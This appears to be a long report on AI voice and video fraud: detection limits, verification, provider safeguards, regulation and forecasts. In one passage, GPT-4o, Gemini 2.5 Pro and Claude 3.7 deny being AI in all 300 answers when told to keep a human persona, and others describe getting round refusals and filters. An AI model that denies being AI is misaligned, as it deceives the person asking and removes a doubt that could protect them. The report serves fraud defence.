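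These faults differ from one generator to another, so detectors do much worse on generators they were not trained on. *AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng et al., 2026) reports on a competition that tested this, scoring detectors by macro-F1, which averages performance on real and fake speech. The best of the organisers' own detectors scored 99.7% on the kinds of synthetic speech it was trained on, but 76.7% on a test with new generators, different recording devices and altered sound. The winning entry reached 90.7%. The top five entries missed an average of 27% of the fakes from one generator, BigVGAN, and 13% to 17% of fakes replayed through a loudspeaker. Entrants could train only on the organisers' data, so a company with a larger collection might do better.

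Sending speech through a call makes fakes even harder to detect. In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) sent real and synthetic speech through Zoom, WeChat, Telegram and four other services and recorded the output. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set to miss the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of real recordings. A detector trained on the original recordings had an equal error rate of 5.4% on similar recordings and 13.8% on the call audio. The services suppress noise and compress speech in ways that keep words intelligible but can remove the traces a detector needs. Training on pairs of original and transmitted recordings cut the rate on call audio to 6.8%. Detectors trained on eight public collections had rates of 34% to 49%, where 50% is no better than guessing.

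*Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) found that, across seven transmission conditions, four statistics about the lowest resonance of the vocal tract stayed almost equally informative about whether speech was fake, while a larger set of measurements became unstable on narrowband phone audio. The four statistics are too weak to detect fakes on their own, but they could help an investigator explain why a recording seems fake.

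According to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), most detection research also uses neutral, read speech, and most detectors expect a complete recording. On a live call, a scammer may imitate a sobbing relative, and the voice has to be checked while the call is still in progress.

Commercial detectors do far better on clean recordings. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, describe an October 2026 ranking of 28 detectors by the company Podonos, which keeps the correct answers secret. The two leading detectors came from Neural Defend, where Selvarajan and colleagues work. Each made three errors in 4,524 clips, and they wrongly flagged 0.1% of the real speech as fake. Other commercial products wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 53.7%, and most of the freely downloadable detectors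 were close to guessing. The clips averaged under five seconds and came from studio-quality sources. Podonos has also made versions of the clips that simulate phone lines, but has published no results for them.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose one call in 10,000 is fake, and a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real calls. Out of a million calls, 100 would be fake and 999,900 real. The detector would catch 95 of the fakes but also flag 9,999 real calls, so about 99% of its 10,094 alarms would be false.

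The general formula is

share of alarms that are correct = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

where p is the share of calls that are fake, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The table applies it to the example and to two of the measured results, again with one fake in 10,000 calls.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Real calls flagged | Correct alarms per million calls | False alarms per million calls | Share of alarms that are correct |
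|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Podonos leaders, studio clips | about 100% | 0.1% | 100 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| Trained on original recordings, tested on call audio | 86.2% | 13.8% | 86 | about 137,900 | 0.06% |

Raising the threshold of the detector in the last row would reduce false alarms but miss more fakes. The 0.1% in the row above comes from two or three mistakes, so the true rate could easily be a few times higher or lower.

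The share of correct alarms depends on which calls the detector checks. If a company ran the example detector only on calls that asked for a transfer to a new account, and one in 100 of those were fake, about half the alarms would be correct. If an employee spent five minutes checking each alarm, running the detector on every call would take nearly nine hours of employees' time per fake caught, while running it only on the risky calls would take about ten minutes. Since many alarms would still be false, it makes sense to check further after an alarm rather than hang up on the customer.

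Knowing whether a voice is synthetic doesn't establish who is calling. Businesses use synthetic voices for ordinary calls, and a synthetic-voice detector would not flag a human fraudster who poses as a bank clerk in their own voice.

### Listening for the scam instead of the voice

Software can follow the conversation instead and warn of scam tactics, whoever is speaking. Google's Scam Detection, available on Pixel phones in 12 countries and on Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the US, does this with an AI model on the phone. If a caller demands gift cards to complete a delivery, for example, the phone sounds an alert, vibrates and shows a warning. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* says that the phone neither stores the conversation nor sends it anywhere. The feature is off by default, beeps during the call so that both sides know about it, and never runs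 on calls with saved contacts. Excluding saved contacts protects privacy, but presumably the feature also misses fraudsters who fake a relative's number, when a cloned voice would be most useful to them.

A scam warning has to come before the victim gives anything away. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (Lee, Sul and colleagues, 2026) tested how early software could give one, using 5,645 synthetic scam calls in Chinese. The researchers labelled each of the scammer's lines with a tactic, such as building trust, applying pressure, or isolating the victim from family, the bank or the police. Models then had to predict whether the scammer would soon ask for information or money.

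Lee and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it raised a false alarm on at most 10% of the calls that never reached the relevant request. In 40 test calls, the scammer gathered information before asking for money. A model that used both the words and the predicted tactics warned at least one scammer's turn before the request for money in 75% of these calls. Using the words alone, it did so in 70%, a difference of only two calls. A version of GPT-4.1 mini, trained further on the words of such calls, gave early warnings in 93% of 27 calls in which the scammer asked for money right away, but in only 18% of the 40 calls that began with questions.

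Every call in the test was a scam, so the test didn't show whether the 10% limit holds for ordinary calls. A bank's real fraud department also mentions suspicious payments and asks security questions, and people would soon switch off a tool that interrupted one ordinary call in ten.

Language models have other weaknesses as scam detectors. Waiting for more of the conversation makes them more accurate but delays the warning, according to earlier work reviewed in *One Size Fits All?* (2025). That work also found that models missed many scams. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) cites evidence that small edits to scam messages can sharply reduce detection. This could matter more with autonomous callers, which word every call differently. In *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026), models did worse with sound than with transcripts,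 mainly because their content filters refused to process calls with threats, swearing or police impersonation. These are common in real scams, though the test had only 100 calls.

### Whether people act on warnings

There is little evidence that warnings change what people do. Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2024), in *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, phoned 72 people without notice, half of them legally blind, and played a recorded scam. Some heard a short spoken warning first, some a detailed one and some none. Only two people pressed the key that the scam asked for, and both had heard the detailed warning. One had trouble with a screen reader, and the other wanted to waste the scammer's time. Nobody in the group without a warning pressed the key, so the experiment cannot show that warnings work.

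Repeated warnings may work better than a single one. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) compared no warning, one warning when the caller asked for financial information, and a live prediction of the scammer's next line at every stage. People who received the predictions stayed the most suspicious. But participants had been told in advance that the call might be a scam, and the study measured suspicion, not whether anyone paid.

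People can also learn to ignore frequent warnings. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suggest interrupting only when a scam is under way and the victim is falling for it, which would require software to analyse the victim's speech as well as the caller's. That would be more intrusive, and few recordings exist for training such software.

A warning may help most by prompting a more reliable check. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes an IT professional who got a convincing call about a suspicious charge, apparently from his bank. After a Scam Detection warning, he hung up and checked the bank's app, which showed no such charge. This is one story, chosen by the company that makes the feature.

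### Asking the caller to prove it

A family can agree on a secret word and ask for it when a caller claims to be a relative in trouble. This is free, and a cloned voice doesn't help an impostor guess the word. But the real relative may forget it, and a frightened parent may believe an impostor who sobs and says she can't remember it. An impostor who learns the word can use it on other relatives, so the person answering should never say it first.

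*CallShield* (2026) uses software in place of a shared code word. Two people's devices share a secret key before any call. During a call, the caller's device uses the key to produce a code and hides it in the speech as a watermark, which the other device extracts and checks. The system needs only the call's audio, so it works without an internet connection. Nobody has to remember a word, but both people need the software, and a thief who could unlock the phone would presumably have the key too.

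The listener can ask an unexpected question, which needs no preparation. This works best when the listener knows the answer and it isn't online. An AI agent may confidently make up an answer, as ViKing did when it gave the wrong name for a chief executive. But an agent with web access could look up many personal facts, a human fraudster may have read the victim's emails, and either can claim to be in too much of a hurry to answer.

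The listener can also ask the caller to do something that is hard to fake. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) proposed giving suspicious callers a vocal task, on the theory that voice-copying software would distort the result. Separate software then checks that the caller did the task in time, and in a natural-sounding voice that matches the one heard earlier in the call. *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 such tasks on recordings from 100 people and on copies made with voice-cloning software. Its detector's AUC was 0.56 on ordinary speech, barely better than guessing, and 0.89 on the ten best tasks. Whispering, cupping a hand over the mouth and playing sound in the background were among the most effective.

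Mittal and colleagues designed the system for the call centres of banks and insurers, whose staff don't know the customers. On a harder set of recordings, people judged 72.6% correctly without help and 79.4% when they could see the software's verdict. Letting the software decide whenever a person was unsure raised the figure to 84.5%, but the software alone was right 87.7% of the time. Half of these recordings were fake, whereas nearly all callers to a real call centre are genuine, so most alarms there would again be false.

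Such tasks also go out of date. The newer voice converter that Mittal and colleagues used defeated six of the nine tasks proposed in *Deepfake CAPTCHA* a year earlier. Tasks may work longer against an autonomous caller. To whisper, for example, its voice model has to support whispering and its language model has to output the right instruction. The Turkish cloning system described earlier could not whisper, but a full-duplex model that can laugh and gasp might be able to.

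On video, the equivalent check is to ask the caller to make a particular movement. A recording like the one in the Hong Kong meeting cannot turn left on request, but a live face swap can because it copies the operator's movements. The movement alone therefore proves little, and it helps mainly by making the swap easier for a detector to spot. The complete system built by Firc and colleagues, which asked for about six random movements, missed two of 72 face-swap sessions and rejected four of 36 genuine ones. Rejecting one genuine person in nine would be a serious problem for a bank opening accounts by video.

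Asking a caller to touch their nose is a harder test for an avatar that an AI agent controls. The avatar in AVTR-1 would fail because it has no hands, but systems that generate the whole picture may soon produce avatars that pass.

Some of these tests are also awkward to request. Few junior employees would ask a finance director to whisper or cover one eye, especially in a meeting with several colleagues.

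### Calling back

In a call-back check, the person who answered ends the call and contacts the supposed caller through a number or channel already known to be theirs. The check works however good the imitation is, because it doesn't depend on spotting a fake. For example, a mother who gets a call in her daughter's voice can hang up and dial her daughter's number. To defeat the check, a fraudster would have to control the daughter's phone or account, or redirect her calls. Mittal and colleagues say that calling back and asking personal questions can often stop scams that imitate a relative.

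Calling a number to confirm someone's identity doesn't work if the fraudster supplied the number, as in ATHR's scam emails. The victim may even feel safer because they placed the call themselves. A bank's number should therefore come from the back of the card, and a colleague's from the company directory. The real person may also not answer, and a fraudster can choose a time when that is likely, such as when an executive is on a plane.

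Some phones have begun to check automatically whether a call really comes from a saved contact. *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) describes a feature that Google began releasing in June 2026. When a saved contact calls, the contact's phone sends an encrypted confirmation. If none arrives, the receiving phone checks with the contact's real phone, and if that phone is not making a call, a warning advises the user to hang up. Both people need Google's phone app. The feature would not help if an impersonator called from an unfamiliar number and claimed to have lost their phone.

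A similar check covers banks. According to Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026), when a call seems to come from a participating bank, Android checks with the bank's app on the phone and ends the call if the bank is not calling. Banks can also list numbers that they never use for outgoing calls. The first participants were Revolut, Itaú and Nubank. A fraudster can avoid this check by calling from a number that doesn't appear to be the bank's, but the call will then look less convincing. Neither feature analyses the voice, so a better voice clone doesn't help a fraudster get past them.

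Many people put off a suspicious caller without any such tool. Of the 116 volunteers who kept their secret from ViKing, 61 refused outright and 48 put the caller off. In a test by Figueiredo and colleagues, the caller posed as a human resources officer and asked for a Social Security number, and 22 of the 40 people who withheld it put the caller off. Delaying is probably easier than refusing because people do not have to decide whether the caller is genuine or accuse anyone of lying.

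This suggests that companies could build on the existing habit of delaying callers, but a delay protects the company only if someone then contacts the person the caller claims to be through a known channel. Otherwise, a more persistent caller than ViKing could send the email that the secretary asked for, or tell the next colleague that the secretary had passed the call on.

### Rules for money and passwords

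Calling back works only if the person on the call decides to do it, and an impersonator will try to prevent that. A company can remove the choice with a rule that employees may not release money, change a supplier's bank details or reset a password on the basis of a voice or face alone. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) argues more generally that staff should treat anything they see or hear as possibly fake until they have verified it another way.

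A company might have someone confirm any new payment account by calling a number already on file, then require a second employee to approve each large payment in the company's own system. A help desk might reset a password only after calling the employee's registered number. A simpler rule is that staff never tell anyone a password, so they don't need to work out who is asking for one.

These rules take time to follow, and they are hardest on people with genuine emergencies. An employee who has lost their phone cannot answer a call to the registered number, and an attacker is likely to tell the same story. The help desk needs another way to verify these callers, such as having a manager confirm the request in person, or attackers can exploit the exception.

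Fraudsters get around the rules by persuading people to skip them. They say a request is urgent so that the target feels there is no time to check, or secret so that the target won't ask a colleague. The Hong Kong fraud began with an email proposing a confidential transaction. At Fideuram, the request was urgent, and a call from the supposed lawyer seemed to confirm it. The bank's chairman would probably have exposed the fraud if he had phoned the lawyer or the chief executive on a number he already had.

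Exceptions for senior staff are especially dangerous because fraudsters impersonate senior staff. If a chief executive can waive the second approval by phone, so can a fraudster using a cloned voice. The rule also needs to protect the employees who enforce it, since a junior accountant who expects trouble for delaying a real executive will be reluctant to delay an impostor.

Banks and phone makers can add a pause to protect people who have no company rules to follow. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes a warning that appears when someone opens a participating banking app while sharing their screen on a call with an unsaved number. The user can end the call with one tap but has to wait 30 seconds to continue. Google says the UK pilot has helped thousands of people end such calls, though it gives no comparison with people who saw no warning.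 A caller who talks the victim through a transfer without screen sharing would not trigger the warning.

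## What AI companies, phone networks and the law do about it

A fraudster who uses an autonomous caller depends on several legitimate firms. ViKing relied on four such firms, and a thief would also need a bank. Police often cannot reach a fraudster abroad, so stopping the fraud depends largely on what these firms do, whether by choice or because they are legally required to.

### Consent checks, blocked voices and watermarks

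Voice-cloning services can ask users to show that the speaker has agreed. The weakest check is a box to tick. A stronger one requires a recording of the speaker reading a set statement, which the service can compare with the voice sample. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a review by the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports, found that four of the six services did not take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The investigators used existing audio of an employee for the review. According to IT Brew (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required only a ticked box or similar declaration.

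The other two services, Resemble AI and Descript, did more. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the investigators easily got past that check. NBC Miami describes Descript's spoken consent statement as the only safeguard that was somewhat effective, but IT Brew reports that it could be bypassed too. The review dates from March 2025, so the companies may have tightened their checks since. Consumer Reports argues that services with minimal safeguards may already be breaking consumer-protection law.

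Some services refuse to copy particular people's voices. In 2024, ElevenLabs began blocking clones of the voices of leading candidates in the American and British elections. Software can do this by comparing each new sample with a list of protected voices, but this protects only the people on the list. A list of politicians does not protect a company's finance director or a mother who gets a call in her daughter's voice.

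A company can keep users from copying real people's voices by offering only preset ones, as OpenAI does with GPT-Live in ChatGPT. The model might still switch to another voice, so OpenAI has used a second program to check the sound. In its 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, OpenAI said this program caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice in the company's own tests. But neither preset voices nor consent checks would stop a fraudster posing as a bank clerk, who doesn't need to copy a particular person's voice.

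A watermark is an inaudible pattern that a generator adds to the sound so that matching software can recognise the clip as synthetic. On a live call, the pattern has to survive noise suppression and compression, and the receiving phone or network has to look for it. Watermarks would be more useful to an investigator who later examines a saved voice memo. A clip without a watermark may be a human voice or may come from software that doesn't add watermarks. Anthropic, whose models can speak their replies, said in July 2026 that it had explored watermarking and was preparing to meet the legal deadlines.

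### Rules for what the model says

The main developers expect their models to admit to being AI when someone sincerely asks. For instance, Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude allows a business to give Claude another name and personality. The business may not, however, have Claude deny being an AI to someone who really wants to know.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports a test in which this rule failed completely. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the instructions from their week-long texting trial, which told the model to keep up a human persona. They asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each in separate sessions. No model admitted to being AI in any of the 300 answers.

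A denial can remove a doubt that would have protected the victim. One participant in the trial asked their partner whether he was using AI to answer, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. The three models are now old, and newer ones may follow the rule better. The researchers reported their findings to the companies in August 2025.

They also tested three filters that companies offer developers for checking conversations. GPT-4.1 wrote the test conversations, 250 of each type. The romance scams covered only the weeks when the scammer befriends the victim. The table shows the share of conversations in which a filter flagged at least one message.

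| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-sales scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance scam | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The filters detected none of the romance scams, and every flag they raised on one was a mistake. In one case, OpenAI's filter classified a fond remark about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. OpenAI's and Google's filters look mainly for abusive language, and a scammer's message asking whether someone has had lunch contains none. Meta's filter can recognise fraud, but only when the wording makes it obvious, as the threats in a tax scam do.

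The researchers suggest examining whole conversations for patterns such as sudden intimacy followed by talk of investments. On a phone call, the current kind of filter would probably do better against an agent posing as a threatening tax officer than one posing as a friendly colleague from IT. The filter works only if the agent's developer chooses to run it, which a fraudster would not do.

Models sometimes refuse to take part in a scam, but determined users can get round refusals, so providers also have to rely on monitoring accounts. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to monitor how its models are used and tests the models for misuse such as fraud. OpenAI investigates misuse of its products.

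Monitoring should work better against autonomous callers than against human scammers who use a chatbot for help. A scammer who asks for a translation of one affectionate message looks like any other user, but an autonomous caller sends the AI provider every line of every conversation, so a hundred calls in which the same "bank" asks for a code should stand out. After closing the account, the provider would still have to stop the fraudster from opening another. The companies don't seem to publish how long such accounts typically stay open.

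### Models that anyone can download

None of these controls applies to an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer has no account to close and cannot see the conversations. Users can remove a filter, leave out a watermark, or train the model further until it stops refusing requests. In its safety framework, Google DeepMind acknowledges that releasing weights may allow people to remove any of a model's safeguards.

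Openly released models are available for every part of an autonomous caller, including voice cloning (Qwen3-TTS is one example). Nobody can recall a model after its release, so a new law or company policy can affect only later models.

Controls on commercial models can make fraud harder even though open models are available. Insiders at scam compounds described using VPNs to reach ChatGPT, presumably because it was better or easier to use than open models. If providers made their services unusable for fraud, criminals would have to use weaker models and hire people who can run them, though this would hinder them less as open models improve.

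### Which safety frameworks track manipulation

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which name dangerous abilities a model might gain and the precautions each would trigger. OpenAI used to track persuasion, which was one of four categories in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risk categories it tracks in April 2025. The remaining categories in its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked category needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI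 said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or folding it into its existing policies.

OpenAI brought manipulation back in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which responds to new laws in California and the EU and lists harmful manipulation among four systemic risks. The framework sets capability tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation, because OpenAI considers its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. No test result on manipulation would therefore trigger a set response. OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework is still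 the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI tracks cyberattack risk and has a "Critical" level for its models' cyber abilities, but it has no such level for persuasion. When it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

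Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) sets a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it when its ability to manipulate could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe additional harm could reasonably result. A lower alert threshold serves as an early warning, and a model that reaches it gets a closer assessment and a response plan. If a model reaches the full threshold, the company has to write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body has to approve it before a general release. DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and may change it substantially. Its researchers have already tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation, in the study by Akbulut and colleagues.

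Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage safety work, and automated research, but none for manipulation. The company covers manipulation in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that it wrote to comply with California's law and other regulations. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation.

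European rules help explain why manipulation keeps appearing in these compliance documents. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that a developer must always assess, and its definition covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

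Ordinary phone fraud fits these frameworks poorly, even where they cover manipulation. OpenAI's examples of manipulation are influence operations and election interference, and it illustrates severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The FBI's total for AI-related fraud in 2025 was below $1 billion, spread across thousands of separate cases. DeepMind has a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe, but uses it only for weapons risks, not for manipulation.

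The thresholds also measure the wrong thing for judging fraud risk. DeepMind's depends on how strongly a model can change what people believe and do, but a model could make phone fraud far cheaper without becoming any more persuasive. Leaving fraud out of the frameworks is defensible, since they are meant for catastrophes and banks can recover some stolen money. But the companies then rely on usage policies and account monitoring to address fraud, and they publish no comparable thresholds for these.

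### What a verified phone number proves

Fraudsters have long been able to display a false number. STIR/SHAKEN, a pair of technical standards that the US required its large phone companies to adopt by mid-2021, makes this harder. When a call starts, the caller's phone company creates a record containing the caller's number, the number dialled, the time and a grade. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key and sends it with the call. The receiving company uses a public certificate to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the record. It may then show a label such as "verified" or use the result to help decide whether to block the call.

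The grade shows how much the first company knows:

- A means that it knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number.
- B means that it knows the customer but has not confirmed the right to the number.
- C means that it only passed the call on, for instance from a foreign network.

Even an A grade shows only that a customer has the right to use a number, not who is speaking, whether the voice is synthetic or what the caller wants. Calls from ViKing's rented numbers could properly have received an A. The record is also lost if the call passes through older equipment that doesn't use internet technology.

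A "verified" label can help a fraudster. Sharevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Edwards and others in which a green "Verified Number" label helped people decide to trust a call but did not help them judge the caller's intentions. "Scam Likely" labels sometimes appear on genuine calls. When this happened, some screen readers did not read out the number, so blind users could not tell that they should answer.

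Caller-ID authentication makes it harder for a caller to make a cloned voice more convincing by displaying the real number of the victim's bank or daughter. It also helps investigators find the phone company that let a call into the network. In January 2024, a political consultant used a clone of President Biden's voice in calls that discouraged thousands of New Hampshire voters from voting in a primary. The calls displayed the number of a local political figure, yet Lingo Telecom, the company that carried them, had given them an A, the highest authentication rating. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, fined the consultant $6 million. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more carefully.

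### Laws on AI callers and impersonation

Weeks after those calls, in February 2024, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law on automated calls. With few exceptions, a caller needs the recipient's consent before using such a voice, even if the software can hold a conversation. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. The ruling now carries less weight in private lawsuits, because the Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that federal trial courts hearing them don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the law.

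The ruling binds the caller. A company that sells insurance with an AI voice has assets to lose and will probably comply, but a scammer is already committing fraud, which carries prison sentences, and has little reason to worry about consent. The ruling matters to criminals mainly because phone companies and regulators can act against mass calling with synthetic voices based on the nature of the calls alone, without having to prove fraud.

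Since April 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has prohibited posing as a business or government agency. It lets the FTC seek refunds for victims and fines in federal court. The rule covers a fake bank clerk whether or not AI is involved. As adopted, it does not cover posing as a private person, such as a relative.

In February 2024, the FTC proposed extending its ban on impersonating governments and businesses to cover private individuals. It also proposed making firms liable if they supply goods or services that they know, or have reason to know, others will use for unlawful impersonation. This liability would apply to a voice-cloning service that ignored obvious abuse, and would give services that rely on a tick-box to confirm consent a stronger reason to improve their checks than any rule aimed at callers.

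The disclosure duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply from 2 August 2026. Developers must design systems that talk to people so that it is clear they are dealing with an AI, unless it is already obvious. They must also mark synthetic sound, images and video in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving developers of generators already on the market more time to add the marking.

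An announcement at the start of a call that the caller is an AI could make a large difference, as it did in the loan-renewal experiment by Luo and others. But fraudsters will not make the announcement themselves, so the duty to disclose works only if developers build it into their products and customers cannot switch it off. The same duties apply to open-source systems, but anyone who downloads one can remove the disclosure and the marking. If most legitimate callers comply, people may also come to assume that a caller who doesn't mention AI is human, which would help fraudsters who ignore the law.

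### Who pays for the loss

Refund rules put the cost of fraud on banks, which can delay or block a payment. The UK has gone furthest. Since October 2024, banks there have had to reimburse people tricked into sending money by domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank usually has to pay within five working days, and the bank that received the money covers half. Banks can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

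Splitting the cost matters because the receiving bank opened the fraudster's account, and earlier rules gave it little financial reason to look for such accounts. A refund doesn't depend on whether the voice was cloned or who chose the words, so better imitation doesn't weaken the rule. Critics argue that guaranteed refunds may make customers less careful or invite false claims.

In the US, a fraud victim's right to a refund depends on who made the transfer. If a thief talks a customer into revealing a password and a code, as ATHR's script is designed to do, and then moves the money electronically, the law generally treats the payment as unauthorised and the bank has to refund most or all of it. If the caller persuades the customer to send the money personally, the customer usually bears the loss. A mother who sends money to a caller imitating her daughter's voice therefore has much weaker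 protection than someone whose account was emptied by a fake bank clerk.

The EU also treats these cases differently, though its lawmakers provisionally agreed in November 2025 to make banks refund customers deceived by someone posing as their own bank. That would cover calls from a fake bank clerk, but not from someone posing as the customer's daughter. Most of these protections don't cover large companies. The British scheme covers only individuals, very small businesses and small charities, and only payments within the UK, so a firm defrauded as Arup was could not use it.

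## How the threat may develop

Forecasts of AI fraud usually give a direction, and only a few are definite enough to check.

### How earlier forecasts have done

In 2025, Roger Grimes of the security-training company KnowBe4 told TechNewsWorld that he expected synthetic voices to have replaced human ones in most voice phishing before 2027. He was talking about real-time voice cloning, and with less than a month to go, the forecast looks wrong, though nobody has the call counts to settle it. The scam software that Huber showed in August 2026 still assists human workers, and victims mention AI in only about 1% of complaints about tech support fraud and an even smaller share of those about government impersonation. The complaints are weak evidence, since victims don't notice a good clone. If recorded messages are included and every number dialled is counted, synthetic voices may already have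 been in the majority when Grimes spoke, because fraudsters were sending such messages in bulk.

A forecast in the same article held up better. NCC Group's researchers were struggling to synchronise a false voice with a false face, but thought a realistic solution was only a matter of time. Avatar software such as AVTR-1 now synchronises the two in live conversation. In these two cases, at least, the technology arrived on time, but criminals did not widely adopt it when expected.

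The consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI could push US fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. The forecast seems to cover most reported internet crime, not just fraud that uses AI, because the 2023 figure nearly equals all the losses that victims of internet crime reported to the FBI that year. Deloitte scored how exposed each of the 26 types of fraud in the FBI's statistics is to generative AI, then assumed growth rates under three scenarios. The table compares steady growth towards $40 billion with the FBI's totals.

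| Year | Steady growth from $12.3bn to $40bn | All losses reported to the FBI | Losses in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $12.3bn | $12.5bn | No figure |
| 2024 | $16.5bn | $16.6bn | No figure |
| 2025 | $22.2bn | $20.9bn | $0.9bn |
| 2026 | $29.8bn | | |
| 2027 | $40.0bn | | |

Total losses have stayed near that line, but to meet it in 2027 they would have to grow by 38% in both 2026 and 2027, after growing by 26% in 2025. AI-related losses alone would have to grow 45-fold in two years. Deloitte's most aggressive scenario put AI email fraud at $11.5 billion by 2027. All business email compromise reported to the FBI, with or without AI, cost $3.0 billion in 2025, up from about $2.7 billion in 2022.

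Official forecasts are vaguer. According to Gulf News' *Financial frauds cost global economy over $442 billion in 2025*, INTERPOL expects fraud to escalate significantly over three to five years, mainly because AI is becoming easier to obtain. Any growth in fraud would fit a forecast in those terms. INTERPOL (2026) gives the 54% increase that NASCUS attributed to fraud campaigns as the rise in fraud-related notices and diffusions, which are alerts that police forces circulate through the organisation. The figure therefore does not measure growth in fraud itself.

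### AI stays an aid to human fraudsters

These forecasts leave out what would make fraudsters change their methods. AI might remain an aid to human scammers, autonomous callers might take over the opening conversations, or agents might run whole campaigns. All three could coexist, since a gang after €95 million has less reason to save on labour than one after $100.

AI could remain an aid without any improvement in the technology. The present arrangement would last as long as low-paid workers cost less per conversation than software, or were better enough at it to justify the extra cost. In the earlier example, a caller on the global average wage cost 22 cents per conversation, or about 12 cents per minute of talk, while ViKing cost 21 cents a minute. Gupta's *Your Phone Line Became the Front Door. Then Everyone Automated It*, a guide that recommends AI phone products, lists a voice-agent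 platform at 11 to 24 cents a minute. If that price covers the whole call, the cheapest software now costs about the same as low-paid labour.

Scam centres still have plenty of workers, though. INTERPOL says that the centres, once a regional phenomenon, now exist worldwide and involve hundreds of thousands of people, many of them trafficked. Police raids could make workers scarcer.

Most of the measures that work against these gangs target the money. The FBI says that Operation Level Up, its effort against cryptocurrency investment scams, has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024.

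If AI only assists human scammers, sellers will keep building tools that set daily targets for workers, gangs will keep recruiting people to chat and talk with victims, and video calls will still have an operator behind the face. Video calls work this way in Russia, according to Orlov (2026), an architect of AI systems. His opinion article, *Как ИИ масштабирует телефонное мошенничество в России*, describes the "avatar" as a mask over a live person.

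### Autonomous callers open and humans close

Software is likely to take over first contact before anything else, because most opening calls fail anyway and a mistake matters little. Orlov says machines in Russia already handle this stage without a language model. A scripted robot listens for keywords and plays a recorded reply to find the few people who pick up and stay on the line. He says the call centre has shrunk but not disappeared.

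According to Orlov, gangs save live AI conversation for selected targets because of its cost. Copying a voice costs almost nothing and only has to be done once, but a gang pays for every minute that a language model talks. He expects gangs to use it on everyone once a minute costs the same as a minute of a scripted robot call.

That condition seems too strict. A robot that cannot answer an unexpected question loses people a better caller would keep. At ViKing's prices, a conversation costs about 36 cents more than playing a recording over the same phone line. With the $136 take assumed earlier, the AI would pay for itself if it found one extra victim in roughly 380 conversations. It is unknown whether it would find that many, but the gap between live callers and recordings in earlier trials makes it plausible.

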